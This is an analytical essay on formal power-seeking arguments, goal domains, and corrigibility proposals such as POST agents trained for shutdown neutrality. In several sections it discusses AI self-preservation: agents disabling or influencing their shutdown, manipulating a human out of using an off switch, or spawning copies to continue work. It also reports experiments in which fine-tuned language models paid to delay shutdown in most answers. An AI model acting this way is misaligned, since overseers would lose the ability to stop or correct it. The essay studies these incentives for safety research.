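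Despite this objection, the counts still hold for an agent that actually maximises a utility function. Applying them to a trained system still requires a reason to think training is as likely to produce one permuted variant as another. Training on the on/off machine could favour the dark screen every time, even though only one in five utility functions over its observation histories ranks that screen first.

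## Which sets of goals preserve the tendency towards power

Turner's counts include every way of shuffling a goal's values, and nobody would choose most of the resulting goals. In Pac-Man, the player scores by eating dots. If we shuffled those scores among all possible screens, one screen would earn a high reward and a nearly identical one a low reward, with no simple rule behind the difference. Designers usually base rewards on a few features they can measure, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Turner therefore asked what happens to the tendency if we count only the goals that somebody might plausibly specify.

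### The closure condition

The proof in the previous section started with a goal that favours shutdown and swapped two of its values to get a goal that favours survival. If we count only plausible goals, the proof works only if the new goal is plausible too. A set of goals is *closed* under a swap if applying the swap to any goal in the set gives a goal that is also in the set.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), state the condition formally. Let A be the outcomes that involve shutdown and B the outcomes that involve survival. Let Θ be the set of goals we are counting, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that an agent with goal θ brings about an outcome in A. Now take any goal in Θ, together with those of its permuted variants that are also in Θ. Suppose we can find n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions whenever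 one of these variants, θ, favours shutdown, meaning that p(A | θ) > p(B | θ):

1. Each new goal φᵢ·θ favours survival.
2. Each φᵢ·θ is in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same goal, even from different starting variants.

Then at least n times as many variants in Θ favour survival as favour shutdown, because each variant that favours shutdown yields n variants that favour survival, and we never count one twice.

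The second condition, the closure requirement, explains why most goals favour "on" when we count goals over observation histories but not when we count goals over action-observation histories. On the on/off machine with T = 3, we showed an even split for action-observation histories by exchanging the values of "off, 0, 0" and "on, 0, 0", and likewise for the other three pairs. Consider a goal that ignores the agent's actions and ranks "blank, 0, 1" highest. After the exchange, it ranks "off, 0, 1" highest, above "off, 0, 0", although the screen stays dark in both. The new goal depends on the dead buttons, so it isn't a goal over observation histories. We can still turn a goal that favours "off" into one that favours "on" by swapping the value of the dark history with that of any lit one. Restricting the set to goals over observation histories therefore blocks the exchange in only one direction,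 which creates a tendency towards "on".

If a set fails the condition, we lose the proof, but most of its goals may still favour survival for some other reason.

### Turner's grids

In Turner's first example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid and can end up in one of two squares on the left or one of three on the right. If its goal can give each square a different value, the best square is on the right in 3/5 of the permuted variants. If the goal instead depends only on the shape the agent ends up on, the tendency to go right is stronger. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. The triangle has the highest value in 1/3 of the variants, so the other 2/3 favour going right. Reducing the number of things the goal can distinguish therefore strengthens the tendency here.

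In the next example, the reward is ax + by, where (x, y) is the agent's position and a and b are weights. Going up leads only to (0, 1), which is worth b, while going right gives access to (1, 0), which is worth a. If going up is best, b must be greater than a, so swapping the weights makes going right best. Going right is therefore at least as good as going up in at least half of the variants.

The argument fails if the coordinates have opposite signs on the two sides. Suppose the path to the left ends at (−1, −1) and the path to the right ends at (1, 1). The two ends are worth −(a + b) and a + b. Swapping a and b doesn't change their sum, so both variants favour the same side, and the theorem doesn't show which side most goals favour. That depends on which weights are plausible, since the agent goes right if both are positive and left if both are negative.

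Turner applied this to the strategy game StarCraft II, imagining a reward equal to a weighted sum of the agent's resources at the end of the game. If any weight is positive, he expected training to produce an agent that gathers that resource and so avoids losing. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, and losing then doesn't affect its reward. Hardly anyone would choose only negative weights, so we can expect most agents trained this way to try to survive, though this prediction is based on what we know about designers rather than on counting permutations.

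Finally, suppose that a goal can only distinguish being alive from being dead. There are two values to assign and two ways to assign them, so the split is even. This is true even if there are a thousand ways to stay alive and only one way to die. On the on/off machine with T = 3, the corresponding goals depend only on whether the screen is lit:

| What the goal can depend on | Items to value | Share that favour "on" |
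|---|---|---|
| Buttons pressed and screens seen | 8 | 1/2 |
| All screens seen | 5 | 4/5 |
| Final screen | 3 | 2/3 |
| Whether the screen is lit | 2 | 1/2 |

Each row leaves out something the row above includes, yet the share rises and then falls. So making goals coarser doesn't steadily strengthen or weaken the tendency.

The number of items doesn't determine the result either. Suppose the goal depends on whether the screen is lit and, if it is dark, on which dead buttons the agent pressed. There are again five items, but four of them now follow "off", so 4/5 of the variants favour shutting down. If the goal depends only on whether the screen shows a 1 at the end, there are two items, as in the last row, but no goal strictly favours "off", because an agent that doesn't want a 1 can turn the machine on and finish with a 0.

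### Agents that don't maximise

The three conditions require only that permuting θ moves the agent's choice from shutdown to survival, so the agent need not maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property *retargetable*, and θ can be any parameter that influences its choices.

They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities 0, 5 and 10 in some order. A maximiser picks the best outcome and a minimiser picks the worst. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. A Boltzmann chooser usually picks better outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes, because it picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility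 and T controls how random the choice is. With T = 1, the probabilities of avoiding the ghost are:

| Utility of the ghost | Utilities of the fruits | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 10 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0 and 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 and 5 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |

Each row covers two of the six variants, since either fruit can have the higher utility. The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser all favour survival in four variants and death in two. The paper says that the satisficer also favours survival in two thirds of the variants, but its own figures show the satisficer favouring survival in only a third, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds, because the satisficer never favours death.

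The minimiser avoids the ghost as often as the maximiser, although it brings about whatever it likes least. A procedure that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three. The tendency arises because the agent survives in more of the outcomes than it dies in, and because it is assumed to choose between outcomes. An agent that presses buttons at random doesn't meet that assumption, just as someone who turns a steering wheel at random isn't choosing a destination.

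### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to show that the tendency towards power depends on whether an agent's parameter assigns value to its opening moves or to what happens later. The agent has five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose it will die unless it begins by going down. If the parameter gives a value to each opening move, "down" has the highest value in only one variant out of five, so most variants lead to death. If the parameter instead values what happens later, most variants make it best to go down and survive.

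The paper's next question is whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps. In the first case, the agent's reward depends on the final screen, and each screen can have any value. Nearly all variants of this goal favour leaving, because an agent that leaves can reach far more screens, with different rooms, scores and collections of items.

A designer would be more likely to reward items. Of the four kinds of item, the first room contains only a key, and the agent can find a sword, a torch or an amulet elsewhere. The paper concludes that at least three times as many variants of the item weights favour leaving the first room as favour staying in it.

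These results assume an agent that can find the best final screen. The early deep reinforcement learning algorithm DQN scored zero on this game because it never reached the first key. Changing the reward for items would make no difference to an agent that never collects one, so DQN can't be retargeted out of the room. Turner and Tadepalli next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and bring back a sword. They argue that if it stays for the key, swapping the weights of the key and the sword will send it out. (By their own description it could hold both items at once, so if both weights are positive, leaving is better even without a swap.)

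They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. A useful method can train an agent for many different tasks, including ones that require long and complicated plans. If so, today's agents may be safe only because they can't learn such plans, and the tendency to seek power will appear as they improve. This claim covers which results a training method can reach, but not which goals developers will choose or how a network will generalise from them.

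### What the parameter is for a trained network

In the Montezuma's Revenge example, θ is the reward that developers give to a training process. The process turns each reward into a policy, so we can ask how the policy would change if the developers permuted the reward. The network doesn't have to value the reward, as long as different rewards produce different behaviour. The closure condition then concerns the rewards that developers might use. Turner thought developers had enough freedom in specifying objectives for the condition to hold in the situations that matter.

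Alternatively, θ could be the goal that the network learns. Turner has since said that the theorems are informative about an agent's internal utility function, expressed in whatever concepts it uses to plan, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) takes this approach, assuming that an agent learns a goal about features of the state and that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid shutdown. The paper shows that we can change its goal from one that favours shutdown to one that favours survival without affecting any reward it received in training. Both goals are therefore compatible with training, so closure holds.

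The on/off machine shows how much this depends on what training leaves open. Suppose the machine is always on during training, and the agent is rewarded for finishing with a 1 instead of a 0. The compatible goals rank the final screens with 1 above 0, but the dark screen can come first, second or last. Two of these three orders favour "on". Now suppose training also offers "off" and rewards it more than either digit. Only the order with the dark screen first is compatible with this training. Any swap that made the agent prefer "on" would give a goal that training rules out, so closure fails and the agent shuts down.

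The result also assumes that the agent learns a goal about states. Suppose that training never offers "off", as before, but the agent may also care about which buttons it presses. From training, we then learn only that its favourite history after "on" ends in a 1. We learn nothing about how it ranks the four histories after "off", and its favourite of all eight is as likely to begin with "off" as with "on". The same training is therefore compatible with a 2/3 share if the goal is about states and an even split if it is about histories.

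Developers can reward actions as well as results, for example by giving a robot a higher score for stopping when told to. This gives us less reason to assume that the learned goal is only about states, and it lets developers train the response to shutdown directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will shut down in a situation unlike any in training. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for agents that are retargetable over actions instead of outcomes, though they also consider such agents less useful.

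### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents those desires by a function that assigns a number to every complete way the world could be. Each number is drawn independently at random from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average for every world.

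In most of Gallow's analysis, a complete description of the world includes which choice Sia makes. He calls this a "grand world" decision. Two different choices then never lead to the same world, just as two different actions never lead to the same action-observation history. Gallow's goals are therefore defined over outcomes as fine-grained as the histories for which Turner found no tendency to favour survival.

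Gallow proves that if Sia makes a single choice, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Suppose she chooses between "on" and "off". "Off" ends the run, while after "on" a random device presses the digits. The expected utility of "on" is the average of four random values, and the expected utility of "off" is a single random value. The average is as likely to be above the single value as below it. The result also holds when different choices can lead to the same world.

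If Sia chooses the digits herself, however, and all the values come from the same distribution, she favours "on" with a probability of 4/5, as in the previous section. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes, one plan takes the first prize and four wait, so she will probably wait. He concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. As before, the bias disappears for the on/off machine if she can keep pressing dead buttons after "off".

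Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, for the same reason that random dots made "on" less attractive in the previous section, and towards keeping her current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she can get the better of two results. If she changes them, she gets a third result. When all three values are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

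A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to pick any plan, she will probably play.

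Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He defends his choice of goal domain on the grounds that real decisions are grand world decisions. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, he argues, we should allow that she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to take humanity's atoms.

This is a good reason not to exclude such preferences in advance, but a weaker one for giving every possible world its own independent value, which makes a preference about dead buttons as likely as a preference about anything else. An agent that only wanted more digits would also prefer not to lose time to an interruption, even if it didn't care about its actions for their own sake.

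When discussing a draft of the paper, Gallow said that the way he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires is the right place to object, but he wanted anyone who objected to say which distribution he should use instead.

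## Goals that depend on part of the history

Gallow's agent may care about every detail of a history, while an agent with a utility function over final states cares only about how things end. Most human goals lie in between, because they depend on only some of what happens along the way.

### Why final states are too narrow

Ngo imagined an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether the author had succeeded, because by the last year the evidence of whether anybody had opened the book five centuries earlier might be gone or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

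Goals about keeping promises and following moral rules also depend on part of the history. Giving a friend £20 keeps a promise only if you made one. A person who refuses to lie cares whether they lied, not just what everybody ends up believing. Ngo thinks almost all humans rely on such considerations to some extent.

The author's goal is an outcome goal, since it depends on what readers do over a thousand years and not on how the author brings it about. The rule against lying depends on the agent's own acts. On the on/off machine, these two kinds of dependence on history have opposite effects on the tendency to stay on.

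### Two scales on the on/off machine

Suppose first that utility depends on the last k screens, where k is at most T − 1. After "on", those screens show k digits, which the agent can choose in 2^k ways. After "off", they are all dark. If we draw the values at random as before, the share of utility functions that favour "on" is

2^k / (2^k + 1)

This is 2/3 when only the last screen counts and 8/9 when the last three do. When k = T − 1, the goal covers the whole observation history, because the later screens reveal whether the first one was lit.

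Now keep all the screens and let the goal also distinguish m of the buttons that the agent presses after "off". There are then 2^m different results after "off", and the share becomes

2^(T−1) / (2^(T−1) + 2^m)

For T = 3, the share rises along the first scale and falls along the second:

| What the goal depends on | Results after "on" | Results after "off" | Share that favour "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
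| Last screen | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Last two screens | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Last two screens and one dead button | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Last two screens and both dead buttons | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

Caring about history doesn't by itself remove the tendency to stay on. Caring about more of what appears on the screen strengthens it, because only an agent that stays on can control the screen. The tendency weakens when the goal also depends on actions that have no further effects, since an agent can still take those after shutdown. If the goal depends on both dead buttons but only on the last screen, there are two results after "on" and four after "off", and the share falls to 1/3.

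The proposals below each try to allow goals like the author's or the promise-keeper's without allowing every possible utility function over histories.

### Grouping histories by what anyone could care about

Wei Dai proposed the compromise between Ngo's two definitions to rescue Yudkowsky's claim that strongly optimised agents will look coherent. He took the claim to mean that the process that shapes an agent tends to detect and fix behaviour that causes a clear loss by the process's own standards. He divided all possible histories into groups, with two histories in the same group if and only if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. The utility function assigns a value to each group.

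If no such process distinguishes between the dead buttons on the on/off machine, the four histories that begin with "off" form one group. No utility function can then rank "off, 0, 1" strictly above "off, 0, 0", and the share of utility functions that favour "on" rises from 1/2 to 4/5. The groups could also be larger. The share is 2/3 if every optimisation process cares only about the last screen, and 1/2 again if they all care only about whether the machine is running. We can't calculate the share until we know what optimisation processes care about, which is why Ngo thought that coherence would add little once we knew.

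The agent we are trying to predict is itself an optimisation process, so if a future AI system cared about the order in which it pressed dead buttons, that alone would split the group. We could avoid this circularity by considering only the process that produced the agent, which is closer to Wei Dai's original reasoning. The groups would then depend on what training can detect, and a training process that scored every button press could distinguish all eight histories.

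Wei Dai's argument also covers only agents that have gone through strong optimisation. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75% that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have done so.

### Adding up value over time

A commenter on Shah's post proposed that utility should build up steadily over time. If an hour in situation A is better than an hour in situation B, then ten hours in A should be better than ten hours in B. The simplest function of this kind gives each state s a fixed value v(s) and adds the values up:

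U = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + … + v(s_T)

Shah's construction no longer works, because the value of a step can't depend on what came before it. On the on/off machine, an agent with such a function can't prefer "on, 0, 1" to every other history, because if a 1 is worth more than a 0 at the last step, it is also worth more at the step before.

These functions depend on the whole observation history, yet they favour "on" no more often than functions of the last screen do. If we ignore the first screen, which appears for only one step, the agent compares T − 1 dark screens with T − 1 copies of its favourite digit, so 2/3 of the functions favour "on", however long the run. If each screen's value can change from one step to the next, and we draw the values uniformly between 0 and 1, the share at T = 10 is about 91%. With no restriction on how utility depends on the screens, the share was 99.8%.

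Dead buttons can still matter when values are added up, though, so we still have to specify that they don't. If "dark while pressing 0" and "dark while pressing 1" can have different values, each side has two options, and the split is even again.

The restriction also excludes the author's goal. Take a version that lasts two years, with utility 1 if somebody reads the book in both years and 0 otherwise. Compare two pairs of histories:

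- The book has readers in both years, or in neither. The utilities of these two histories add up to 1.
- The book has readers in the first year only, or in the second year only. These add up to 0.

In each pair, one history has readers in the first year and the other doesn't, and the same is true of the second year. If utility were a sum of yearly values, the two pairs would have equal totals.

Another commenter suggested sliding a window of several steps along the history, scoring the part inside it at each position, and adding up the scores. A two-year window is long enough for the two-year book, but the original goal needs a thousand-year window. If the window is as long as the whole history, Shah's construction works again.

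### Outcome goals under a rule

We could also keep a utility function over final states and add a rule against certain acts. Turner discussed a simple version for an agent with an off switch:

U(history) = 0 if the agent disables the switch, and R(final state) otherwise

Here R is always positive, so any history in which the agent obeys the rule beats any in which it doesn't.

Suppose the final state is worth 10 if the agent is still running and 1 if it isn't, and there is a 30% chance that a human will switch it off. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Without the rule, it would do better to disable the switch and get 10. The rule makes disabling the switch worth 0, so the agent leaves it alone.

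But the agent can still try to talk the human out of using the switch. If it is sure to succeed, it gets 10 without breaking the rule. Turner noted that manipulation can still be optimal under this function, and he thought the approach "hacky" because it just picks out the bad action and forbids it. The on/off machine has the same problem. Under a rule against pressing 1 at step 2, the agent can still reach all three final screens, so "on" is still optimal for 2/3 of utility functions over final screens.

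The rule is also weaker than it looks when the agent is unsure what counts as breaking it. Suppose an act is worth 10 if permitted and 0 if forbidden, and the agent is 95% sure it is permitted. Its expected utility is 9.5, so the agent will choose it over a clearly permitted act worth 9.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a preference that depends on whether somebody has made a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, unless told to drop it. Thorstad uses the example against Thornley's theorem that, roughly, an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about tampering with its shutdown button only because of the results. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects human preferences will care whether it tampered with the button *after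 a human asked it to shut down*. It may also take the request as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous.

This goal depends on very little of the history: whether there was a request, what the agent did about it, and how things turned out. But it requires an agent that already cares about human preferences. Thorstad accepts this, and argues that people who expect catastrophe need to defend the assumption that an agent would care so little about those preferences.

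### Byrnes's mixed preferences

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes responds to the argument that a powerful AI system can't be corrigible because it will care only about the future state of the world. He considers an agent that cares about both reaching an outcome and how it gets there.

He distinguishes preferences by their role in a decision. An agent choosing between two courses of action has preferences purely over future states if it considers only what the world will be like afterwards, usually long afterwards. It can care about more than one future time, such as the years 3000 and 4000. An agent with other kinds of preference can also care about what happens during the course of action. The author in Ngo's example could have preferences purely over future states, since the thousand years of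 readers come after the writing.

Byrnes originally called the second kind "preferences over trajectories", but changed the term in the post because it confused readers. One reader had objected that, according to Turner's results, preferences over trajectories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. That is true of preferences over observation histories, but not of preferences over action-observation histories.

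In Byrnes's sketch, an AI system judges each plan by how well it fits two concepts:

- "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe"
- "the humans will remain in control"

It then combines the two scores. Byrnes has suggested a weighted average, perhaps with a minimum acceptable score for human control, but he leaves the choice open.

An agent that maximizes a weighted average of paperclips and human control can act differently from one that requires a minimum control score. Suppose that seizing every factory would produce a million paperclips and score 0 for human control, while asking permission would produce a thousand and score 1. With a weighted average, the agent asks permission only if a full point for control is worth more than 999,000 paperclips, so it would seize the factories if there were enough of them. With a minimum score of 0.9, it rejects the seizure no matter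 how many paperclips the factories would produce.

But a minimum score gives the agent a reason to search for plans that fit the concept "the humans will remain in control" without leaving humans in control as we intended. A critic argued in the comments that we can't just hope to avoid such cases when the optimiser is very powerful. The critic also found the proposal too vague to assess, and asked Byrnes to write the second preference mathematically for a toy environment. If that preference was incoherent, the critic expected the agent to lose out through something like a money pump, until the paperclip goal determined most of what happened in the long run.

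The money-pump worry doesn't apply if both scores are fixed for each history, because their weighted average is then an ordinary utility function over histories and the agent has no circular preferences to exploit. The worry is more serious if the same plan can score differently depending on how somebody describes it, which could easily happen when an agent matches plans to loosely defined concepts.

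Byrnes answered that a concept can be imprecise and extend over time without being incoherent. People manage with concepts such as "going to the football game", which covers the journey, the match and what they expect to happen there. He admitted that he couldn't formalise such concepts, and said nobody else could either. He also argued that the agent wouldn't remove its own concern for human control, because a plan to do so would score very badly on human control. He said he intended the post to rebut a claim that this line of research is hopeless, not to show that it will work. He had become somewhat more sceptical of it over the previous two years.

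### Utility over policies

Whether humans control an AI system depends partly on what the system would do in situations that never arise. Suppose two agents turn the machine on, press 0 and press 1, and nobody asks them to stop. One would have stopped if asked, and the other would have refused. Their histories are identical, so no utility function over histories can rank one above the other. A commenter on Turner's work therefore considered utility functions over policies, since a policy also specifies what an agent would have done if asked to stop.

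Another example from the same discussion shows why this could be useful. We want an agent in a hallway to walk to the right-hand end when a switch is set to R, and to the left-hand end when it is set to L. If we keep changing the switch, the agent will repeatedly pass the same spot in different directions, so no fixed ranking of positions explains its behaviour. If we instead give it utility 1 for being at the end that the switch indicates, an agent at the wrong end may find it easier to flip the switch than to walk. A utility function over policies can reward the agent for being *disposed* to follow the switch, whichever way it points, so flipping the switch gains it nothing.

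As the commenter pointed out, defining utility over policies is even more permissive than defining it over complete histories. We can make any policy optimal by giving it utility 1 and every other policy utility 0. Assigning utilities at random doesn't favour "on" either, since every policy that begins with "on" has a counterpart that differs only in beginning with "off".

The commenter's remedy was to let utility depend only on certain features of a policy:

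U(π) = r(f(π))

Here f(π) lists the features that matter, and r gives them a value. If f(π) is the final screen that the policy produces, 2/3 of the functions favour "on". If f(π) is the whole action-observation history, the split is even. For a goal about human control, f(π) would have to include how the agent would respond to requests that nobody makes. So the proposal lets us express such goals, but f alone restricts them, and we still have to choose f.

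### Preferences only between histories of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. It can therefore care about anything that happens before it shuts down, but not about when it shuts down.

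On the on/off machine, we can treat "off" as ending the agent's run at step 1. A POST agent can then prefer "on, 0, 1" to "on, 0, 0" but have no preference between "off" and either of those. Thornley takes this to mean that the agent would choose between "on" and "off" at random, then press its favourite digits if it chose "on". Since such agents favour neither option, there is no share favouring "on" to calculate. As with the violin and the boat, no utility function represents these preferences.

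Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property that he calls Neutrality. Roughly, a neutral agent never pays a cost to change the probabilities of different shutdown times. Suppose that an agent is writing a legal summary and can spend some of its effort on making a late shutdown more likely:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
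|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Influence shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will influence its shutdown. A neutral agent won't, because doing so lowers its score by 2 whenever shutdown comes. If influencing shutdown didn't lower its score, however, Neutrality would allow either choice.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward for training such agents, and published their results in a journal in 2025. The agent repeats a task several times. On attempt i, its reward is

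λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where c is its score, m is the best possible score for a run of the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent gets the best score for its chosen length each time. Its first reward is 1. If it picks the same length again, its second reward is about 0.95, but if it switches, the reward is about 1.05. All the attempts look the same to the agent, so it can't take turns deliberately. The best it can do is to choose a length at random and then perform as well as possible.

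The early experiments used simple agents that collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay their shutdown. These agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively at each length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. The neutrality score measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 when the agent always chooses the same length to 1 when each length is equally likely. The usefulness score is the fraction of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects.

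| Training algorithm | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | new | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C | new | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also fine-tuned language models, but later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of those results. In October 2026 they updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* with new experiments that used larger models and put the options in random order. They trained four models on 2,048 prompts that described a task and asked when the model would like to shut down and how good its work should be. For example, it could shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one scoring 9 or 7. A POST agent should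 choose the analysis scoring 5 half the time and the one scoring 9 the other half.

On new kinds of task, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. A perfectly random model would have scored about 0.90, because the researchers estimated the score from only eight answers per prompt. The models almost never chose the worse piece of work.

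A harder test used 500 problems like the legal summary, which had not appeared in training. The researchers then added 300 problems in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid to influence its shutdown:

| Model | Main test: ordinary | Main test: new reward | Small gains: ordinary | Small gains: new reward |
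|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The new reward lowered every figure, but on the main test all four models still gave something up to influence their shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. A neutral agent would score zero. The larger effect for small gains is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test for it was designed after the pattern was noticed in the main test.

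The results suggest that the models learned something about shutdown in particular, though much less than Neutrality requires, and didn't just become more erratic. After training, they still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when this improved their work, and in no more than 8% when it lowered both their expected score and their score at each shutdown time. Random noise also can't explain why Qwen3-14B fell below 50% on the test with small gains, since noise would only pull its answers towards an even split.

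### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that indifference to the length of a run makes an agent less useful, because more time often allows it to do more good. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long run. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets two coins. A POST agent chooses between them at random with even odds and gets 1.5 on average. If the long run offers 100 coins, the POST agent averages 50.5. Its average loss can grow without limit as the long run offers more coins, but with two lengths and even odds, it is never more than half of what the agent could have had.

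The usefulness scores above don't reflect this loss, because they compare each run only with other runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They hope the loss will be small in practice, because an agent usually can't be certain when it will be shut down, whatever it does. It faces lotteries over shutdown times, as in the legal summary, and a neutral agent still produces the best work it can for each possible shutdown time. They haven't yet tested whether such agents would be useful overall.

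POST also leaves one way around shutdown. Thornley concedes that an agent could create other agents to carry on its work if this improved its results for every possible shutdown time. He expects exact copies to be neutral too, and he argues that the original wouldn't give anything up to keep them secret, so people would probably notice.

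## Counting policies instead of utility functions

The claim that most goals favour power depends on how we count goals. So far we have counted utility functions, but we could count policies instead. This seems to avoid choosing a goal domain, because a policy specifies only what the agent does.

### The policy count

On the on/off machine with T = 3, a deterministic policy specifies seven choices: one at step 1, one after each of the two possible first actions, and one after each of the four possible pairs of actions. Each choice has two options, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies. Switching only the first action pairs each policy that begins with "on" with one that begins with "off", so 64 policies begin with "off". For a run of T steps, there are 2^(2^T − 1) policies, and half of them begin with "off".

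This matches the even split for utility functions over action-observation histories. But the policy count also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to list the actions. If the machine had two identical "off" buttons, two thirds of policies would switch it off.

### From utility functions to policies

We can turn a measure over utility functions into a measure over policies, called the *induced* measure. We draw a utility function at random and find the policy that chooses optimally after every history. If several policies tie, we pick one of them uniformly at random. A policy's weight under the induced measure is the probability that this procedure picks it.

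If utility depends on action-observation histories, the two counts agree completely. There are 40,320 ways to rank the eight histories and 128 policies, and each policy is best for exactly 315 rankings. No policy can be best for more rankings than another, because we can exchange the values on the two sides of any choice, as we did for "on" and "off".

The counts come apart when utility ignores actions:

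| What utility depends on | Best policies for each utility function | Weight of each "on" policy | Weight of each "off" policy | Total weight of "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons and screens | 1 | 1/128 | 1/128 | 1/2 |
| All screens | 8 | 1/80 | 1/320 | 4/5 |
| Final screen | 16 | 1/48 or 0 | 1/96 or 0 | 2/3 |

In the second row, the 64 policies that begin with "off" all lead to the same dark history, so they split the probability that this history is the agent's favourite. The 64 that begin with "on" split the combined probability of four histories. In the last row, half the policies have no weight, because they can be optimal only if the agent values both digits equally.

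Even the agreement in the first row depends on the dead buttons. If "off" ends the run, half of the 16 policies still begin with "off", but 4/5 of utility functions over action-observation histories favour "on". So the policy count measures possible behaviours, and it predicts what agents with goals will do only if those goals are as arbitrary as the behaviours.

### Policies too large to build

Almost none of the policies in the count could physically exist. A policy with no pattern needs a lookup table with an entry for every history. For 300 button presses, that is about 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Policies with shorter descriptions are rare. At T = 10 the table takes 1,023 bits, and fewer than one policy in 10^29 has a program at least 100 bits shorter, because there are far fewer short programs than policies.

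The commenter who repaired Shah's construction used this point to defend part of the argument Shah was attacking. Real AI systems must be compressible, meaning that their behavior can be described much more briefly than in the full table. The commenter suspected that compressible agents would also tend to be coherent in a more meaningful sense, closer to caring about states than about whole histories.

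Shah answered that the randomly twitching robot is compressible too. A record of a thousand random twitches may need a thousand bits, but the robot that makes them is simple. The commenter also borrowed Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that seems to understand mathematics but thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be hard to build because the error would conflict with everything else it knew. Shah thought this supported coherent beliefs, which are different from having a goal. He accepted the broader point insofar as it rested on what is efficient for people to build.

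Weighting policies by simplicity doesn't settle the choice between "on" and "off" either. Suppose we halve a policy's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. We can reverse the first action of any program by adding a short instruction of, say, 10 bits. Each policy's counterpart then has at least 1/1,024 of its weight, so the share that begins with "on" can be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.9%, which rules out very little. The exact share depends on which simple policies have the shortest programs in the chosen programming language.

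### When a utility function helps to predict behaviour

The reply to Shah that called his argument technically sound proposed using simplicity differently, to judge when describing a system as a utility maximiser is worthwhile. Under this proposal, a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser with a particular utility function and particular beliefs.

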